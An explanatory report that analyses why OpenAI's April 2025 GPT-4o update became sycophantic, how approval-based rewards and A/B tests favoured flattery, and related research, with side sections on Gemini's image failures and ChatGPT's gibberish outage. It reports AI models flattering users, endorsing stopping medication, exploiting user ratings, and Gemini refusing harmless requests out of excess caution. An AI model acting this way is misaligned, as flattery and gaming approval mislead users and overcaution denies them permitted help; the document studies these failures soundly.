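Attempts to repair the training also had mixed results. Safety examples did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but they improved the test scores. The team also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the chat model learned to talk users out of traveling instead.

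No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. They call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. The study shows that models trained this way can learn to find and exploit a weakness in user ratings, even a rare one, but it cannot show how many of a real product's users have that weakness.

### Google's images of people

Two well-known product failures of February 2024 had other causes. Google added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini at the start of the month. Users soon shared its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that it also appeared to refuse to draw white people. Google paused the generation of all images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an explanation the next day.

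Raghavan (2024) wrote that account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, as the Google senior vice president responsible for search. He says Google had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and wanted it to work for users all over the world. He writes that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what it describes.

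Raghavan names two mistakes. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and this produced the false historical images. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

He doesn't claim in his account that either mistake made the other worse. But together they could easily look to users like one deliberate policy, because a request for a Viking might produce a Black one and a request for a white person might be refused.

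Raghavan does not explain what "tuning" involved. It could mean further training, hidden instructions or software that rewrites a user's request before the image model receives it, and each of these would fail for different reasons. He says that the excessive caution developed "over time", but not what changed or whether this happened before or after the launch. He also does not say which requests Google had tried before launch. A few dozen prompts about historical scenes would probably have exposed the first mistake, because Google could state the correct behavior plainly afterward.

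Google's promises suggest that it thought its checks had been too weak, but they don't show which check had failed. Raghavan said that work on the feature would include "extensive testing" before it returned. In a memo to staff that Michigan Public (2024) quoted, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming.

### ChatGPT's nonsense text

On February 20, two days before Google's pause, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with nonsense. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) describes invented words and incomplete sentences. OpenAI acknowledged the problem on its status page at 3:40 p.m. Pacific time, and VentureBeat reports that the company announced seven minutes later that it had identified the issue. The status page shows normal operation about seven and a half hours after the first notice. Gizmodo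 puts the recovery nine hours later, at 11:14 a.m. Eastern, perhaps because it misread 11:14 p.m. Pacific.

The explanation is only a few sentences long. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an "optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses its next token. Software stores each token as a number, and the model was choosing slightly wrong numbers. The inference kernels, small programs that each perform one of the calculations needed to run a trained model, gave incorrect results on some configurations of graphics processors (GPUs).

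The numbers were only slightly wrong, but the text became incoherent. If the error was in the token numbers themselves, a number one higher can stand for an unrelated word. A single wrong word also affects everything generated after it. OpenAI mentions no fault in the trained model itself in its account.

OpenAI says the change was meant to improve the user experience, but does not specify what would improve. The company had missed how the new code behaved on certain hardware. It does not name the hardware, say whether it had tested the change on those processors, or say how many users received nonsense. It also does not say whether the kernels miscalculated the probabilities or garbled a correctly chosen token. Anthropic's later accounts of serving faults in Claude were far more detailed.

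This failure was easy to notice because the output was gibberish, and OpenAI could fix the code without retraining the model. Users have much less reason to complain when a model praises them too much.

### Where the tipping point lies

Research published by early 2025 gave engineers reason to expect that adding a thumbs-up reward to a chat model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would create some pressure toward flattery. It also gave them reason not to trust a rising reward score or a standard sycophancy test. It did not show how large a weight on the reward would be safe.

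To find the best model with Gao and colleagues' formula, a company has to measure α and β on its own system, and small errors in either can change the result greatly. For example, with invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the best model lies at a KL divergence of about 20 nats. If β is 0.5 instead, it lies at about 7. The formula also describes optimization against a single reward model, with a gold score for comparison. A company that combines several imperfect rewards has no such score for what it wants.

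Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) came closer, since they worked with several rewards at once. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which adapts their method, describes it as training a model past the point where quality starts to fall, noting the reward at that point, and keeping later training at that reward. Because this limit has to be found by experiment, every new combination of rewards needs new runs. The decline is also not always gradual enough to give a warning. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that true performance sometimes dropped suddenly as researchers made a model larger, while the reward used in training kept rising. Its tasks, such as managing a simulated pandemic, were very different from conversation.

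Han and colleagues at Meta, who published their experiment with heart reactions in May 2025, also relied on trial runs and judged a weight of 0.1 acceptable. But at that weight the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before, because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation.

A 2026 result would have let the engineer calculate whether training would increase sycophancy. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether training raises or lowers sycophancy depends on how agreement with the user correlates with reward in the starting model's own answers. For a small amount of training, sycophancy rises if answers that endorse the user's view receive more reward on average than the rest.

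When training combines several rewards, their weighted differences add up. Suppose the existing rewards give endorsing answers 0.2 points less than other answers on average, and a thumbs-up reward gives them 1 point more. If the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.1, the total difference is −0.1, and training makes the model less sycophantic. Above a weight of 0.2, the total is positive (+0.1 at a weight of 0.3, for example), and training makes the model more sycophantic.

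This holds only near the start of training. Later, the highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can reverse the result. The engineer would also need a way to recognize endorsing answers in the starting model's output, so would have to suspect sycophancy before measuring it.

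## April 2025: How GPT-4o's update became sycophantic

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday night the company was changing the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI later wrote that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle.

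### What the update contained

OpenAI gave few details when it released the update. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company listed changes to when and how GPT-4o saves memories, better skills in mathematics and science, and a more active effort to guide conversations toward "productive results". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

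OpenAI gave a fuller list of the changes a week later, in its postmortem of May 2. The update combined candidate improvements in the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and each had looked beneficial on its own. To make better use of feedback, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a user knows things that a paid rater doesn't, such as whether the suggested code ran.

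The postmortem leaves out most of what an engineer would need to reproduce the result. It doesn't explain how OpenAI turned clicks into a score, how much weight the score had, what the fresher data consisted of, or which stage of training used it. It also doesn't list the other changes.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives some details of the process. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, aiming to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI released the version it called HH internally.

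### What users saw

People noticed the change within hours and posted screenshots. One user described a made-up trolley problem in which he had saved a toaster instead of three cows and two cats. According to CNN (2025), ChatGPT replied that he had "prioritized what mattered most to you in the moment", and that his choice was revealing rather than wrong. When another user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT's reply began, "I am so proud of you."

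A BBC report by Gerken, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, describes a screenshot in which the chatbot apparently praised a user for getting angry at someone who had asked for directions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when another user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the business had potential. Sometimes the flattery had no bearing on any decision. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant*, quotes a user who begged the chatbot to stop after it told them they had "just said something deep as hell without flinching".

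Screenshots are poor evidence of how common such replies were. People share the most absurd ones, and a user's custom instructions or earlier conversations can influence a reply without appearing in the screenshot. OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on the medication case, but it did confirm the general pattern. It said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI did not say in either of its two posts how often this happened.

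### Changing explanations

The earliest explanation came from an OpenAI employee, in a social media post that VentureBeat quoted while users were still complaining. The employee wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that prompting could fix the problem. According to The Decoder, he argued that when a model is trained to be sycophantic, the behavior is in its weights and changing the instructions cannot remove it. OpenAI later described the new system prompt as a quick way to reduce much of the harm, but it still withdrew the model.

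On April 29, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its account of what had happened. The company wrote that it had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On this account, OpenAI had measured satisfaction too early, since a user may enjoy praise on the first day but find it tiresome or harmful a month later. The company promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

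In its second diagnosis, on May 2, OpenAI said it now believed the individual changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new signal based on it had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI didn't mention short-term feedback in this post, but it didn't withdraw its earlier diagnosis either. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had called the first post "relatively thin". He welcomed the second and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

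OpenAI called its second diagnosis an "early assessment" and said each change "may have played a part". Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI also published no ablation. It could have retrained the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and so on, and reported how much flattery remained each time. Without such results, readers have to rely on the judgment of OpenAI's staff, who could see the training data and had worked on the problem for a few days.

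The two posts also describe the thumbs data differently. The first presents it as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the second says that the April update introduced a signal based on it. Willison was surprised that the company seemed to be using the clicks in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks less directly, for example to choose training examples, and turned them into a score for RL only with the April update. In that case, the engineers would have had some experience with the data but little with training a model to maximize a score based on it.

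The remedy depends on the diagnosis. If the problem was the time scale, OpenAI should replace clicks with a measure of whether people remain satisfied. Han and colleagues at Meta found that, among new users of the company's chatbot, a thumbs-up rate ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 5% higher odds of still using the product in the second week. This gives some reason to doubt that a longer time scale would be enough, since a company that rewarded its model for two-week retention might get much the same behavior as one that rewarded thumbs-up clicks. However, the finding is only a correlation, and continued use is not the same as lasting satisfaction. If the problem was a weakened primary signal, the remedy is to restore that signal's influence, and the length of the measurement period matters less.

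### How a good signal loses its influence

The primary signal could lose influence without becoming any less accurate, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, because few people enjoy hearing that their plan is bad. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins on the primary signal alone, but with weights of 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, the flattering answer wins with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, against 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 for the honest one.

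The table's last column shows the flattering answer's share at the optimum of the RL objective, assuming the two answers start out equally likely and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.05.

| Weight on primary | Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.03% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 20% |
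| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 69% |

The primary signal gives the same scores in every row and always scores the honest answer higher. The two answers tie when the thumbs signal has about 36% of the total weight. Even if the engineers keep the primary signal's weight at 1 and add the thumbs signal on top, the flattering answer wins once the thumbs weight exceeds 0.57.

The thumbs signal does not have to be faulty either. When one answer has working code and the other doesn't, the working code scores higher on both signals, and adding the thumbs data makes the training more reliable. The signals conflict only when users like the better answer less. An engineer who tested the new reward on a broad mix of prompts could therefore see an overall improvement and still have a model that praises people's bad business plans.

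OpenAI has not said how the primary signal became weaker. The company may have lowered the signal's weight, other signals may have outweighed it, or scaling the combined reward may have reduced its effect. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is the closest public example of such weakening. Han and colleagues left the weight on helpfulness unchanged, but at their largest weight on hearts, helpfulness fell from 70% to 54% of the total weight. They attribute the model's loss of helpfulness to a fixed optimization budget, under which optimizing more for hearts leaves less for everything else.

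### Three harmless changes

According to the postmortem, the changes tipped the scales "when combined", but they could have done so without interacting. Suppose the honest answer starts with a lead of 0.40 points over the flattering one, and the two are equally likely before RL. Three changes to the training each reduce the lead by 0.15, whether or not the others are present. At the optimum, the odds of flattery against honesty are exp(−lead/β).

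| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Flattery at β = 0.05 | Flattery at β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| One | 0.25 | 0.7% | 8% |
| Two | 0.10 | 12% | 27% |
| All three | −0.05 | 73% | 62% |

At the lower β, each change alone raises flattery from 0.03% to 0.7% of answers. An engineer who tests one change by reading a hundred answers has an even chance of seeing no flattery. Adding up the three increases gives a forecast of about 2% for the whole update, but the actual figure is 73%.

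The effects on the scores add, and so do the effects on the logarithm of the odds, so each change multiplies the odds of flattery by e³, or about 20. The first increase is hard to notice because flattery is still very rare. The second raises it to about one answer in eight, and the third to nearly three in four. Each change can therefore pass an accurate test on its own, even when no change interferes with any other. With the higher β in the last column, the problem is easier to notice early, because one change alone produces flattery in 8% of answers.

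A change can make flattery more likely without altering the score r, because the optimum also depends on the starting model ρ and the prompt x. A thumbs signal changes the score, new training data can change the starting model, and memory can add facts about the user to the prompt. All three can multiply the odds of a flattering answer, although different teams may have built them and tested them differently. Their effects are not equally strong, however. With β at 0.05, newer data that doubled the odds of flattery in the starting model would have the same effect as reducing the honest answer's lead in score by only 0.035 points.

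The shift would be less sudden in practice than in the example, which has only two possible answers, a single prompt and training that runs all the way to the optimum. Real prompts differ in how much more likely the non-flattering answer is at the start. Where the difference is small, one change is enough to make flattery the more likely answer, so the share of flattering answers across all conversations would rise more gradually than in the table.

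The example also shows how two different accounts of the cause can both be right. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams met at OpenAI's offices on the Monday, examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users had liked. This sounds like a single cause, whereas OpenAI's May account blames several changes. In the example, removing any one of the three changes from the finished update cuts flattery from 73% to 12%. A team that removed only the thumbs reward would conclude that it had caused most of the problem, but the team would have found equally good evidence against either of the other changes by removing that one instead.

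### Was the previous version already too agreeable?

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. This version, called GG inside the company, dated from late March. By their account, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

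Other remarks from that week support this account. Altman blamed "the last couple of" updates for making the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". The Decoder reported on April 26, a day after the release, that he admitted the model still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) also attributed the new personality to a series of updates.

If earlier releases had already weakened the model's preference for honest answers over flattering ones, the April update may have needed to add only a little to make it sycophantic. A change can pass its test on one version of a model and still cause a failure in a later version that is already closer to failing. The rollback would then have reversed only the most recent shift toward flattery.

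### Later tests of OpenAI's explanation

Outsiders cannot train GPT-4o with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so researchers have since tested individual steps of OpenAI's explanation on other models and data.

One step in the explanation is the claim that user feedback favors agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta's study of October 2026, measures how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one in three datasets. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in an older dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the most relevant because its voters are ordinary users judging answers in their own conversations, much like people who click a thumb in ChatGPT. More than half of the comparisons in Chatbot Arena were ties.

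The averages hide a group of cases that resembles the screenshots of April 2025. When a user made an invalid moral claim or misjudged a personal conflict, people on Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In the Anthropic dataset, where paid workers played the user, the margin was only 3.4 points. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Arena users' preference for agreement was about twice as strong when the claim was consequential as when it was trivial.

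Even the weak average preference can have a strong effect after training. Excluding ties, Arena users chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would score that answer 0.36 higher. With a weight of 0.4 on this reward, the honest answer's lead shrinks by 0.14 points, nearly as much as from each change in the three-change example. The weight and β are again invented.

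*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested the next step, in which optimization turns a preference in the reward into behavior. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then used best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n replies. As n grew, sycophancy became more common on the questions where endorsements had scored higher and less common on the others.

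The same reward can therefore lead a model to correct some users and flatter others, and a single average over all questions can hide the flattery. The result supports OpenAI's account of which way a biased reward pushes a model, but the reward models in the experiment were not trained on thumbs clicks. The researchers conjecture that sycophancy increases when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as is always the case with thumbs clicks, because that person is likely to share the mistake in the prompt. The figures for moral claims in Meta's three datasets fit the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

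Only the experiment by Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on real users' reactions and then released it to real users. The heart reward made the model more cheerful and "bubbly", with more exclamation marks. Its answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers do not explain the extra hearts. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. People are likely to want validation in these conversations, and tests on mathematics or coding would not detect a problem in them. The experiment did not measure sycophancy, so it confirms the change of tone but not the endorsement of bad decisions.

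Other research shows that a model can become sycophantic without any user clicks. In a second experiment, *From Preference Data to Personalization* trained a small Llama model with a language model as the judge. When the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than when the instructions played down the same values. The paper deliberately selected values likely to mislead the judge; values chosen at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

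Yang and colleagues challenge the focus on rewards more directly. They had found that their three open models were mostly sycophantic before preference training began, and they traced the sycophancy to the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreeing with a user from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training. Datasets about personas tended to score high.

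This makes the "fresher data" in OpenAI's list a more plausible cause than the postmortem suggests, if any of that data went into SFT. It doesn't rule out the thumbs signal. Yang and colleagues also found that, for all three models, the answers people or judges preferred scored higher on the pattern than the rejected ones. None of those models had been trained on clicks from millions of users.

Evidence that memory can increase sycophancy has become stronger since OpenAI's postmortem. Meta's researchers gave 14 models the same set of messages, each written as if from a particular invented user and meant to invite agreement. Placing a profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even when the conversation was with a different user. A long, impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly, so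 the added length does not explain the increase. The profiles were artificial, and GPT-4o's memory may work differently. But the effect appeared without further training, and test questions with no user history would not detect it.

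## April 2025: Why the tests passed and GPT-4o's update was released

OpenAI put the April update through its usual release checks, and the quantitative results supported releasing it. Some staff who had talked with the model disliked its manner and had doubts. OpenAI released it anyway and admitted in its May 2 postmortem that this was "the wrong call".

### What each check found

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's engineers trained many versions of the update and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. They tried these on some ChatGPT users in A/B tests, and the version called HH did best. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also ran a "vibe check", judging HH by talking with it. The newspaper's account agrees with OpenAI's on most of the results, but in it the testers object much more clearly.

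| Check | The company's account, May 2025 | The newspaper's account, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally looked good, especially those of behavior | HH was among the top scorers for intelligence and safety |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the release process | None yet, but work on one was underway |
| A/B test | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily |
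| Expert spot checks | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off; some worried about its tone and style | The team found HH too eager to keep talking and to validate users, and opened a Slack channel about sycophancy |

No release test measured flattery, so the good offline scores were little evidence that the update would avoid it. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

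Others had already built sycophancy tests. Anthropic had one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The day after OpenAI's first statement, VentureBeat reported that the developer Tim Duffy had already made a benchmark comparing sycophancy across models. HH might still have passed a borrowed test. The public tests by Sharma and colleagues deal largely with factual questions, and a model can stick to correct answers while praising a foolish business plan. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, two of those tests often missed harmful models. OpenAI needed a test for unearned praise and the endorsement of bad decisions, and someone had to suspect those problems before building one.

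### Approval as a reward and as a test

OpenAI trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company looks at the same kind of rating in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in such a test whether it solved people's problems or flattered them.

The overlap between OpenAI's training signals and its tests seems to be older than the April update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". OpenAI also used similar side-by-side tests to calculate a model's "win rate", one of its internal measures. It may therefore have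 added the thumbs signal to a model it had already trained to win comparisons.

The formula for the optimum of RL shows how little an approval test can reveal about such a model. Let T be the approval an answer gets from users, and let w be the weight of T in the reward. The optimum is then proportional to ρ·exp((r + wT)/β), where r stands for all the other rewards. For any quantity Q that one might measure in the model's answers, differentiating the average with respect to w gives

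change in average Q per unit of w = Cov(Q, T) / β

Cov(Q, T) is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more approval also tend to have more Q. If Q is the quality of the answer, giving approval more weight can raise or lower average quality. But when Q is approval itself, the covariance becomes the variance of T, which is never negative. So more weight on approval raises average approval, whatever users' reasons for liking the answers, unless they like all the possible answers equally.

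The invented business plan example gives an idea of the size of this effect. The honest answer scored 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on approval, and the flattering one scored 0.6 and 0.9. With β at 0.05 and no weight on approval, the model is almost always honest. Adding approval with a weight of 0.6 makes about 60% of the answers flattering. Average approval rises from 0.20 to 0.62, so an A/B test that counts clicks would show a large improvement, but the average primary score drops from 1.00 to 0.76.

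Real training stops short of the optimum, and a reward model can misjudge what users like, so a win in the A/B test is evidence that the training did what it was supposed to do. But it does little to show that approval was the right thing to train for.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to choose among candidates, which added selection pressure after training. If the remaining candidates were about equally good at science and coding but differed in how much they flattered people, choosing the one users preferred would tend to select the most flattering.

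The rate at which users came back was a somewhat more independent measure. Neither account says that OpenAI trained the model to raise it. But HH's testers complained that the model was too eager to keep conversations going, and that habit could bring people back without helping them.

The same model that won the A/B test drew loud complaints within hours of its release, perhaps because A/B tests measure averages. A new version can win 55% of comparisons even if some of the people who preferred the old one detest it. Participants also see only their own conversations, whereas after the release users compared screenshots and could see that ChatGPT was giving other people similar praise. The most worrying cases would have been hard to find even in a very large test, because someone who has stopped taking medication may well click thumbs up on a reply that congratulates them for stopping.

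### The decision to release

OpenAI describes the decision as a choice between good numbers and "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users who had tried the model responded well, and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI had reason to trust user feedback over its other tests. According to the Journal report that Low reposted, early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. When OpenAI placed one anonymously on LM Arena, a public site where people compare models, it did far better than expected. GPT-4o then brought in many more daily users, an increase that one person who had worked on it called a "wow" bump. Engineers kept using the signals for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

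The two accounts differ most on what the testers said about HH. OpenAI writes that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that it "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created its Slack channel specifically to discuss the problem. These statements could both be true if OpenAI meant that sycophancy was not on the list of things testers had to check, but not if it meant that nobody raised the problem.

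Neither source is neutral. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake to angry users within days. Some of the newspaper's sources spoke anonymously, about half a year later, when the outcome was known, and people tend to remember their objections to a decision as firmer than they were. Still, the number of employees and the detail about the Slack channel make it likely that some staff had named the problem before the release. OpenAI's phrase "slightly off" probably understates what they had noticed.

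Simon Willison thought the biggest miss was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' vibe checks. Whether that was unreasonable at the time depends partly on how often testers complain about updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI has not said. But user approval was used both to train the update and to test it, so winning an A/B test can make it more likely that an update is sycophantic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic, and that testers complain about 80% of those and 30% of the rest. After a complaint, the chance that the update is sycophantic is 23%. If 95% of sycophantic updates win their A/B test but only 60% of the others do, a win raises that chance to 32%.

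OpenAI treated users' approval as a reason to discount the testers' doubts. It should have strengthened those doubts, because we would expect users to like the update if the testers were right. By contrast, the A/B test could have refuted a complaint about slow answers or poor code, because users would have noticed those faults too.

### Five days in April

Staff completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, and watched early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the next two days. By Sunday they had concluded that the model was not behaving as they wanted, and late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Some users had the new model for up to five days.

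The system prompt was a faster but weaker tool. VentureBeat reports that Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, called system prompts too blunt to teach a model something as subtle as disagreeing gracefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report for a later model, similarly says that system prompts change a model's answers less than further training does.

The company caught the problem this quickly because people complained in public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators at the time searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. If the flattery had been strong only with users who welcomed it, few would have complained, and the usage figures would have looked good.

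### What became of the promises

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give spot checks more weight and explain even small updates, including their known limitations. It planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch, but only "in some cases".

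In its first statement, on April 29, OpenAI promised users a choice of personalities. By the autumn, users could pick styles such as "candid" or "quirky".

In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 card included results from the sycophancy evaluations the company had promised. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad reply, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, its replacement gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040. Lower scores are better. In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with gpt-5-main among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

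These figures may also be circular. OpenAI had scored the models' answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. If it used the same scoring method in its evaluation, the evaluation would miss any flattery that the scoring had missed in training. The card does not say whether the methods differed. The live measurement is better evidence because real users wrote the messages, but it still depends on how OpenAI decided which answers were sycophantic.

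Outside tests support the claim of improvement but suggest it was smaller. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models through the chat interface. ChatGPT pushed back more and was less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn. The paper also compared API tests from early October 2025 with an earlier benchmark's results from mid-August. GPT-4o's results were about the same, but GPT-5's had completely reversed, so a figure in a system card can go out of date within months.

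*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots the sycophancy of many models from across the industry against their release dates and finds no general improvement. Every model gave people more considerations in favor of their position than against it. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the trend is too weak to distinguish from chance. This measure differs from OpenAI's, so GPT-5 could have improved on one and not on the other.

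*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which OpenAI published in October 2025, introduced tests for two harms closely related to sycophancy. One test covers emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the other covers conversations in which the user shows signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, published that November, says that both tests are now part of the review before release. Neither addendum gives a figure for sycophancy, so readers cannot use them to see how later versions compare with the August scores.

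The table shows the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policy, as each addendum reported it.

| Default model in ChatGPT | Reliance, October | Reliance, November | Mental health, October | Mental health, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, version of August 15 | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.273 | 0.251 |
| GPT-5, version of October 3 | 0.976 | 0.986 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | – | 0.945 | – | 0.883 |

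The test exaggerates the large jump between August and October because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. Almost any different model will do better on its predecessor's failures. The first row also shows that the same version can score quite differently a few weeks later, perhaps because the tests changed, as OpenAI had warned they might.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant although it did worse than its predecessor on both tests. On emotional reliance, the share of failing answers rose from 1.4% to 5.5%, and OpenAI called the declines on both tests slight. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, and early measurements on live traffic were too uncertain to confirm the decline. Releasing a model under those conditions can be reasonable, but the addendum gives no score that would have blocked the release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promise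 to block launches was binding.

OpenAI's later system cards describe more realistic tests. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), staff took recent conversations with an older model, had the new one rewrite the last reply, and labeled the results automatically to estimate how common a problem would be in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports long conversations with simulated users, in which emotional reliance was slightly worse than before but not significantly so. OpenAI also checked its live experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies of this kind.

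OpenAI made its firmest commitment to blocking models because it worried about a different danger, harmful actions by capable agents. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), models based on Astra must pass alignment evaluations before OpenAI's own staff can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI introduced this rule after the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI says it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. It still has commercial reasons to use that feedback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, according to the Journal, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. A spokeswoman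 said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That may well be true, but staff now have to limit the influence of user feedback while meeting Altman's request to make better use of it.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable". Many users disliked its colder tone, and one told Altman that the upgrade had killed off a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

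OpenAI later decided to retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some complained that GPT-5.2 had more guardrails and discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

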